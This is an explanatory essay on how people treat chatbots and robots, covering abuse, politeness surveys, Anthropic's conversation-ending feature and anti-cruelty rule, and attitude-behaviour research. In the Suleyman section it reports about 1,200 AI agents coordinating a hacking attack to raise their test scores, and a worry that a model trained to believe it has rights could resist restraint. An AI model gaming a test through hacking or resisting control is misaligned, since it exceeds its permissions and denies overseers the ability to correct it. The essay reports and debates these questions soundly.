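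A chatbot's reply can change how an abusive user feels. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) had 98 people insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants. One assistant avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. People felt guiltier and less angry after talking to the empathetic assistant than after either of the others.

Guilt might discourage someone from being abusive again, but the experiment measured only feelings, not later behavior. The participants were also following instructions. They may have felt guilty because they had been rude to a chatbot that answered kindly and had not made them angry. A person who has just lost an hour's work to a chatbot's mistake might find the same sympathetic reply infuriating. Zeng's data suggest this, since hostility followed apologies there.

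*Taming Toxic Talk* comes closer to measuring how a chatbot's manner affects the way people treat it. In its first wave, 29% of the conversations in which people answered the bot's opening question included hostility. In the second wave, the researchers tried different approaches, including a more conversational one, and hostility fell to 11%. The bot's manner may therefore have a large effect, though other differences between the two waves of participants could have contributed to the drop.

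### Saying please and thank you

People seem to be polite to chatbots much more often than they abuse them, at least by their own account. In a survey that the publisher Future ran in the United States and Britain in late 2024, about 70% of AI users said they were polite to it. Most of them said it was the right thing to do. A minority said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. If they meant it, their motive was self-interest rather than concern for the AI.

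*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 US adults, recruited through Prolific, how acceptable they found different ways of using and treating AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 of the 100 items, so each average is based on ratings from about 70 people. Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy scored higher than anything else on the list, including all the practical uses of AI.

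| Treatment of AI | Average acceptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| Apologising to an AI for confusing instructions | 5.25 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| A business requiring employees to treat AI with courtesy | 4.45 |
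| Overloading a personal AI to see whether it breaks | 3.16 |
| Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant | 2.82 |

People can find it acceptable to thank an AI without thinking they owe it thanks. The low rating for persistent rudeness is better evidence that they think some courtesy is due, because it means they disapprove when courtesy is missing. They were much less sure that an employer should be able to demand courtesy, and 65% of those who rated that item called it unnatural.

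The ratings don't show why participants thought rudeness was wrong. Participants could tick any of five qualities for each item. For rudeness, 45% ticked "unnatural", 28% ticked "dishonest" and 8% thought it benefited someone. None of the five options concerned the AI's feelings or the rude person's character. Some participants may have been thinking of the assistant, and others of children listening or the character of someone who shouts at a speaker. The same uncertainty applies to the players who refused to harm a chatbot for money because it was "just wrong".

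People approve of thanking an AI but also accept shutting one down when it says it is conscious and asks to continue. Eriksson and colleagues call this a paradox, but the two views may be more consistent than that implies. The AI in the question only claims to be conscious, and most people doubt such claims. Someone who thinks the AI feels nothing can consistently be polite to it out of habit and switch it off without regret. Thanking it also takes almost no effort, whereas keeping it running for as long as it asks could be very expensive.

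The shutdown ratings are closer to the experiments with pleading robots than most survey questions are, though they concern different systems. On average, people found it acceptable to shut down an AI that asks to keep existing, but about a third of those who heard the robot Nao plead left it running.

Habit probably explains much of people's everyday courtesy to chatbots, as the media equation implies. Some people may also believe that politeness gets better answers. Chat logs don't show which motive a user had, because the user types the same "please" either way.

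None of these studies has both survey answers and chat logs from the same people, so the two can't be compared directly. Zeng and colleagues analysed messages from people whose moral views they didn't know. Eriksson and colleagues asked people about their experience of thanking and apologising to AI, which were both among the five most familiar of the 100 items, but didn't check any conversations. People may remember being polite to a chatbot better than they remember insulting one. The low rate of abuse in the logs is broadly consistent with most people disapproving of persistent rudeness, but it could also be low simply because people are busy asking for things like recipes and computer code.

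A researcher could ask volunteers whether insulting a chatbot is wrong and then, with their permission, read conversations they had before the survey. In those earlier conversations, the volunteers would not have been behaving better because they knew someone was watching, but those with the most embarrassing logs might decline to take part.

### Letting a chatbot end the conversation

Most of these studies measure abuse or try to discourage it for people's sake. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, let two Claude models end conversations in its consumer apps, partly for the chatbot's own sake. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the company is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has moral status, and presents the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does.

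The company based the decision partly on tests of how Claude Opus 4 behaved. The model showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress when users wanted harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. Most of the examples involve dangerous or illegal requests, such as help with terrorism, rather than insults. Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect it, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to do so if someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new chat or continue the old one by editing an earlier message.

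When Anthropic announced that Claude could end conversations, it gave no figures for how often this would happen, saying only that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company has not published any since. A journalist tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* but couldn't get the model to end the conversation. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the feature operating very rarely.

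### A rule against cruelty

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic announced the rule on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. Most of the other prohibitions in the same list, such as those on bullying and on promoting self-harm, protect people.

CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing, which make up much of what researchers find when they search logs for abuse. The policy deals separately with two of the largest remaining categories, jailbreaking and sexual content. If Claude's users resembled those in Zeng's data, the rule would apply to only a small part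 of the 0.90%.

Sood (2026) says in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the conversation will remain the main way of enforcing the rule, and notes that the rule doesn't mention banning users. But the overall policy allows Anthropic to warn, suspend or remove anyone it suspects of breaking its rules, so a persistent abuser could presumably lose their account. The company hasn't said how many users, if any, it has penalised under the new rule.

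Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects to the thinking behind such measures. He published his main argument, *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), three weeks before Anthropic announced the rule. He says that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and that there is growing evidence that consciousness may arise only in living things. In his view, calling the question uncertain wrongly suggests that both sides have similarly good evidence.

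He also argues that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain. When Claude then expresses that uncertainty, he says, this is a result of the training and not evidence of an inner life. This is a good objection to relying on what Claude says about itself. The tests of Claude Opus 4 came before the version of the document he criticises, but they have a similar weakness, because training also shapes which requests a model avoids. But circular evidence doesn't show that Claude feels nothing, and Anthropic's stated position requires only that it might feel something.

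Suleyman worries more that a very capable AI trained to believe it may have rights could become impossible to restrain. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated a hacking attack to improve their scores on a test, and asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unfairly imprisoned. The incident is a reason to take loss of control seriously, but the agents acted without that belief, so it can't show how much worse the belief would make things. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft will not adopt comparable measures while he is in charge of its AI.

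The disagreement depends on how likely it is that Claude can feel and on whether protecting it makes it harder to control. If Suleyman is right about control, Anthropic's precautions may do far more harm than the company assumes. But if Claude can suffer, doing nothing could allow harm on a very large scale. A rule for users raises less concern about control than training does, because a company could forbid cruelty without teaching its models anything about their welfare. A company that agrees with Suleyman that models feel nothing could still adopt such a rule if it thought cruelty was bad for the people who engage in it.

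Both measures can change what people do without changing their opinions. A user whose chat ends must stop or start a new one, much as the children in Osaka had to stop when the robot moved towards an adult. Because insults tend to build up during a conversation, ending the worst conversations early should reduce the number of abusive messages, even if as many people are abusive. Some users may also treat a closed chat as a victory and try to provoke another. To tell whether the rule makes people more considerate, Anthropic would have to count how many users become abusive, not just how many insults they send.

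## Does a person's stated concern predict that person's conduct?

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to each one to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. His 1934 article encouraged psychologists to doubt that attitudes guide behavior at all.

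LaPiere's article shows that far more establishments said they would refuse guests than actually did, but it could not have shown that the answers failed to predict conduct, because almost every establishment acted the same way. Even if the one that refused had replied to the letter and said no, the correlation between answer and act would have been only 0.03. The Eindhoven experiment with robot shocks had the same problem, since all 20 participants went to the maximum. LaPiere's letter also differed from the situation the staff had faced. The person who answered it may not have been the clerk at the desk, and LaPiere's question was about a whole people, whereas the clerk had met two neatly dressed, smiling travellers.

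### What attitudes usually predict

Later research found a stronger link between attitudes and behavior. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 for a behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure. If half of a group thought it wrong to hit a robot and half spared it, a correlation of 0.41 would mean that about 70% of those who objected spared it, compared with about 30% of the others.

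Several findings suggest that the link would be weaker in experiments with robots. Wallace and colleagues found that the correlation fell to 0.30 when both social pressure and difficulty were one standard deviation above average, and an experimenter holding out a mallet puts considerable social pressure on a participant. In *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, a dissertation covering 240 studies, Wallace (1993) found that attitudes predict whether people help or harm less well than whether they approach or avoid something. Kraus's average may also be slightly too high for this purpose, because the correlations were higher in studies that relied on people's own reports of their behavior.

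Attitudes also predict behavior better when people are sure of them and have direct experience of the subject, but nearly half of the census-matched AIMS respondents had none of the listed experiences with robots and AI. In three studies, *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence* found that people's overall attitude was a poorer guide to their behavior when their thoughts and feelings about something conflicted. Many of the people told to hit Pepper described this kind of conflict. They knew it was a machine but were upset anyway. A correlation of 0.2 between concern for robots and conduct toward them would therefore be fairly ordinary, and wouldn't show that people are unusually insincere about machines.

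### Robot rights and one blow with a mallet

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* that an attitude predicts an act well only if both concern the same thing. They described attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time. In the research they reviewed, strong relations appeared only when at least the target and the action matched closely. Psychologists call this the compatibility principle. The table applies it to the question "Do robots deserve rights?" and the mallet task with Pepper.

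| Element | "Do robots deserve rights?" | The mallet task | A question that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Robots in general, perhaps future ones | One particular Pepper | This Pepper |
| Action | Granting rights | One hard hit on the head | Hitting it on the head |
| Context | None given | A laboratory, at an experimenter's request | For this experiment |
| Time | None given | Immediately | Today |

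The question about robot rights doesn't match the behavior on any element. Someone who opposes robot rights can still refuse to hit Pepper because it looks expensive, and someone who supports rights for robots that feel can hit Pepper because they're sure it doesn't. Both people are consistent, but both would lower the correlation between stated concern and conduct.

Stated attitudes can fail to predict conduct even when they are measured reliably. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study by Stephen Corey, who used an established and reliable scale to measure students' attitudes to cheating and found a correlation of just 0.02 between those attitudes and the students' behavior. They also recount Fishbein and Ajzen's complaint that researchers often used very broad attitudes, such as attitudes to religion, to predict specific acts such as going to church.

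Not all of the evidence favours close matching. *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour* combined studies of giving and found a correlation between attitudes and intentions of 0.46 in studies that met its standard for specifying target, action, context and time, and 0.56 in the others. But intentions, like attitudes, are questionnaire answers, and people may find it easier to make two vague answers agree than two precise ones. Kraus looked at behaviour rather than intentions and found higher correlations when the attitude and the act were equally specific.

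However, a question matched closely to the act, such as whether it would be wrong to hit this Pepper today, for this experiment, comes close to asking people what they are about to do. Their answers might predict very well whether they hit the robot without showing whether a general concern for robots influenced them. A researcher interested in general concern could instead keep the broad question and observe a wider range of conduct, such as whether the same person insults, shakes, switches off or helps several machines over a few weeks. A general attitude might be related to a person's conduct across all these acts even if it predicted no single act well.

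### How a real link can look weak

Observing several acts also reduces measurement error. The reliability of a measure is the extent to which it gives the same result when repeated, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it really is, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude measure × reliability of conduct measure)

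A good questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.8. A single yes-or-no act is probably much less reliable, because a person's mood or a misheard instruction can change the decision. In the trolley experiment with real shocks, about a third of participants switched when they faced the choice again. If their choices had split evenly both times, the correlation between the two would have been 0.33, which is a rough estimate of the reliability of a single choice. That estimate is probably low, since seeing someone receive the first shock gave people a reason to change their minds, but 0.3 is a reasonable figure for an example.

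Suppose the true correlation between concern and sparing a robot is 0.5. The researcher should then observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.24. If half the people in a group are concerned and half spare the robot, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the concerned people spare it and 25% of the others do. At 0.24, the figures are 62% and 38%.

A small experiment could easily miss a link this weak. With 40 participants, the chance of a statistically significant result would be about one in three. An 80% chance would require roughly 130 participants, and most of the experiments in which people harmed or switched off a robot had fewer. Bagozzi and colleagues found that low statistical power could also explain some published conclusions in research on attitudes, intentions and behavior.

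More reliable measures bring the observed correlation closer to the true one. If the true correlation were 0.5, adding up ten acts of the same kind would raise the reliability of the conduct measure to about 0.81 and the expected correlation to 0.40. With a single act and questions as noisy as those Wang and colleagues used to measure permissibility (a reliability of 0.288), the expected correlation would be 0.15.

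Noise can't explain every weak result. Correcting Corey's correlation of 0.02 for noise, by dividing it by 0.49, raises it only to 0.04. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If some people want to seem kind, they may express more concern and also treat the robot more gently, which would make the observed correlation too high. Researchers who attribute a weak result to noise should therefore measure the noise by observing the same people more than once. The three rounds of the AI Harm Game would allow this.

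### Questionnaires checked against intentions

*Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (Nomura, Kanda and Yamada, 2019) presents a scale that measures how far people think robots count morally and should be cared for and protected. In an online survey of 200 people, scores on the scale predicted how helpfully people intended to behave.

*Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), a review in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots, found that the scale met 5 of 13 checks (38%). The reviewers found no definition of moral concern and no list of the final questions. The paper presenting the scale is only two pages long, so the low score may reflect missing information more than a bad scale. The database's entry for a related questionnaire, *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024), says its developers listed all the final questions.

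When developers tested a 2025 version of the Moral Concern for Robots Scale, they compared people's scores with their willingness to help in short written scenarios rather than with observed behavior. Agreement between the two sets of answers shows that the scale measures something consistent, but it doesn't show that the scale predicts conduct, because it is easy for people to say they would help.

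Research on saving energy suggests that testing a scale of concern against people's stated intentions could overstate how well it predicts their conduct. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* reports that attitudes had an average correlation of 0.57 with what people intended to do but only 0.31 with what they said they had done. The estimate for behavior that researchers had measured directly was 0.34, but it was so uncertain that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.67. If the same pattern holds for robots, a scale that predicts willingness to help quite well might predict actual help only about half as well.

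Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed research on how moral consideration spreads from one kind of being to another. They found that most studies of people and AI had measured intentions rather than behavior. One exception they mention is a 2016 study in which children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. This finding links the children's conduct to their experience of animals, but not to anything they said about robots.

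### Answers and acts from the same people

Some experimenters have compared what people reported with how the same people treated a machine or, in one case, an animal. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Experiment | What people reported | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao's plea, Germany | Negative attitudes to robots | Time before switching it off | The plea delayed only people with less negative attitudes |
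| Nao's plea, Hungary | Negative attitudes to robots | Switched it off or not | No significant difference (p = 0.388) |
| Toy bug and mallet | Empathic concern for others | Time before hitting it | 6.4 seconds in the upper half, 3.6 in the lower |
| AI Harm Game | Selfishness and psychopathy | Harmed the chatbot for money | Higher scorers were more willing |
| Mice, Ghent | Approval of harming one to save more | Redirected the shock or not | No significant link (p = 0.406) |

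None of these questionnaires asked people whether the act they later had a chance to carry out would be wrong, so the table can't show that stated moral concern fails to predict conduct. By the compatibility principle, a general dislike of robots should predict poorly whether someone switches off a particular Nao robot that acts frightened, so the Hungarian result is about what one would expect.

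The mouse experiment and its larger successor suggest that studies would be more likely to detect any link between stated concern and conduct if their questions matched the behavior more closely and they had more participants. Answers to dilemmas about people did not detectably predict what the Ghent students did to mice, but they modestly predicted what participants in the later experiment did to human volunteers. The later experiment also had about four times as many participants, which alone may explain the difference.

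In the table, traits that concern other people seem to predict conduct somewhat better than attitudes to robots do. Compassionate people hesitated longer before hitting a toy, and callous or selfish people were quicker to take money for hurting a chatbot. Perhaps people treat machines more according to their general character than their opinions about machines. This conclusion is tentative, because the experiments measured different acts and the people who hit the toy with a mallet described their own compassion afterwards.

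The beetle experiment is a better model for a direct test. Participants said whether bugs deserved moral consideration before deciding whether to grind up beetles. A robot version could ask people whether it would be wrong to hit a robot like Pepper for research, placing the question among others about different subjects. Some weeks later, the same people would get several chances to hit one, knowing that they could decline.

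### When treatment changes belief

Even a strong correlation in such a test might not mean that concern guided conduct, because how people treat a machine can also change what they believe about it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, had 129 people in Japan read about a relative's housework robot, HK-12, that had broken down. Some imagined repairing it with a screwdriver, and others imagined moving it to the next room. In two other versions, the participant only watched the relative repair or move it.

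People who imagined repairing the robot HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). They also granted it more moral rights, agreeing more with statements such as "HK-12 should be protected from harm", and were more reluctant to throw it away. Watching a relative repair the robot had no such effect. This helps rule out the explanation that people simply think more highly of a robot that works, since the relative's repair should also have left it working.

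Tanibe and colleagues explain this with a theory that people understand moral acts as having both a doer and a recipient. When people imagine a kind act toward a robot, they complete the picture by supposing that the robot can enjoy it. The evidence is fairly thin, with only about 32 people per version, and participants only imagined helping a robot. The researchers also found no effect on people's reluctance to hit HK-12 with a bat, although nearly everyone was already very reluctant.

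The same theory predicts that harm will make a victim seem more able to suffer. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), by Marieke Wieringa and colleagues, tested this in two experiments with 429 and 677 people. Participants read about a robot called George and a man called Dr Richardson. In the first experiment, Dr Richardson either oiled George's circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Some participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and others that it had no emotional abilities. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7, of whether George could feel pain in the second experiment.

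| | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| George has no emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Reading about the abuse of George, a robot, made people slightly less certain that it felt nothing, but most still doubted that it could feel pain. The abuse did not significantly change how much of a mind they thought George had overall. Wieringa and colleagues then compared people who had given similar pain ratings, and found that those who had read about the abuse credited George with less mind, especially less capacity for feeling. The researchers take this as a sign that people also dehumanized the robot, perhaps to justify the harm, as people may do with animals they eat.

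This second finding may be partly a product of the analysis. If the story of abuse raised people's answers about pain and changed nothing else, someone who would have answered 2 would now answer 3. They would then seem to think less of the rest of George's mind than a person who answered 3 without reading about abuse, even though their opinion of it hadn't changed. The rise in perceived pain doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer result.

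These effects make it risky to ask for attitudes only after the act. Imagine 100 people who all rate a robot's capacity to feel at 10 out of 100. Half spare it and then raise their rating to 15 because they were kind to it. The other half smash it and lower their rating to 5 to feel better about what they did. A researcher who asks only afterwards will find that the people who gave higher ratings spared the robot, even though belief did not affect anyone's choice.

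The error can also go the other way and hide a real tendency for people who think a robot can suffer to spare it. If harming a robot makes it seem more able to suffer, the people who harmed it will rate that ability higher afterwards. In Osaka, some of the children who said their attack was stressful or painful for the robot may have come to think so only after attacking it. It is unclear how far the experiments with George apply to these children, because participants in those experiments read about someone else's cruelty, whereas a child who has just kicked a robot has a motive to deny that it hurt.

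Asking people about their concern before the act may make them gentler. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning people to answer before the act, after it or never. If people who answered first were no gentler than those who never answered, the question probably had not affected their conduct. Any difference between answers given before and after would show how much the session had changed beliefs. Caviola measured beliefs before and after the earlier version of the AI Harm Game and found a small rise, but the chatbot's vivid descriptions of its feelings could have caused that rise regardless of what people chose.

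### True priorities or a reflex

Suppose someone says robots deserve no moral consideration and then gives up money to spare one. Some would say the choice reveals what the person really cares about, while others would call it a reflex that the person would reject on reflection.

*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that later writers misread LaPiere as showing that attitudes and behavior differ. In this reading, LaPiere considered a true attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and the gap was between that tendency and people's answers on a questionnaire. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes his view that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

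This view applies well to robots. Most survey respondents have had little reason to think about what they owe a machine, and they lose nothing by giving a careless answer. A person who turns down a bonus has at least given up money for their position. People may also learn something about their own values by meeting a robot that they couldn't have reported beforehand, just as people sometimes learn how attached they are to a house when they have to sell it.

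The best argument for the reflex view is that people can see their own reaction as a mistake. Someone who jumps back from a harmless spider doesn't have to conclude that it was dangerous. In the ball-tossing game, people included the neglected AI player even though "they knew they were tossing a ball to a virtual agent", according to senior researcher Nejra van Zalk, quoted in Neuroscience News. If social cues trigger habits that people developed with other humans, as the media equation holds, kindness to a machine may be one of those habits applied by mistake.

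Cruel conduct can also be a poor guide to a person's priorities. Few people would conclude from Milgram's experiment that his volunteers valued a study of memory above a man's life. The beetle experiment shows this more precisely. Nearly everyone complied with a plain order, but only a minority did when the experimenter added that the decision was theirs. That extra sentence can hardly have changed how much participants valued beetles, so the conduct of at least one group did not reflect its priorities.

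People may also spare a robot to protect their reputation. In the experiments with George, participants judged Dr Richardson much less caring and helpful in general if he had harmed the robot. Anyone who expects to be judged like that has a reason to treat a robot gently in front of a researcher, whatever they think it feels.

Reflection isn't always more trustworthy than impulse. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that their participants may have felt an automatic sympathy for George and then reasoned it away, and they cite research in which people saw fewer victims in seemingly harmless wrongs when they had time to think. Thinking longer might have corrected an error, or it might have given people time to find an excuse. The researchers say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A quick answer in an online survey may also involve little reflection.

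Conduct is most reliable as evidence of a person's priorities when the person is free to decline, gives up something they value and makes the same choice repeatedly. Few of the experiments with robots meet all these conditions, and a single blow or press of a switch is too unreliable to reveal one person's priorities. What people say deserves more weight when they have had time to consider it and have no recent act to justify.

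To test whether people stand by what they did, researchers could tell those who left Nao running that its plea was scripted and triggered by a hidden operator, then offer them the switch again. Someone who now turned it off without hesitation would be treating the earlier choice as a mistake. Someone who still left it on might have a settled objection or might only want to look consistent, so it would be better for a different researcher to make the offer some weeks later.
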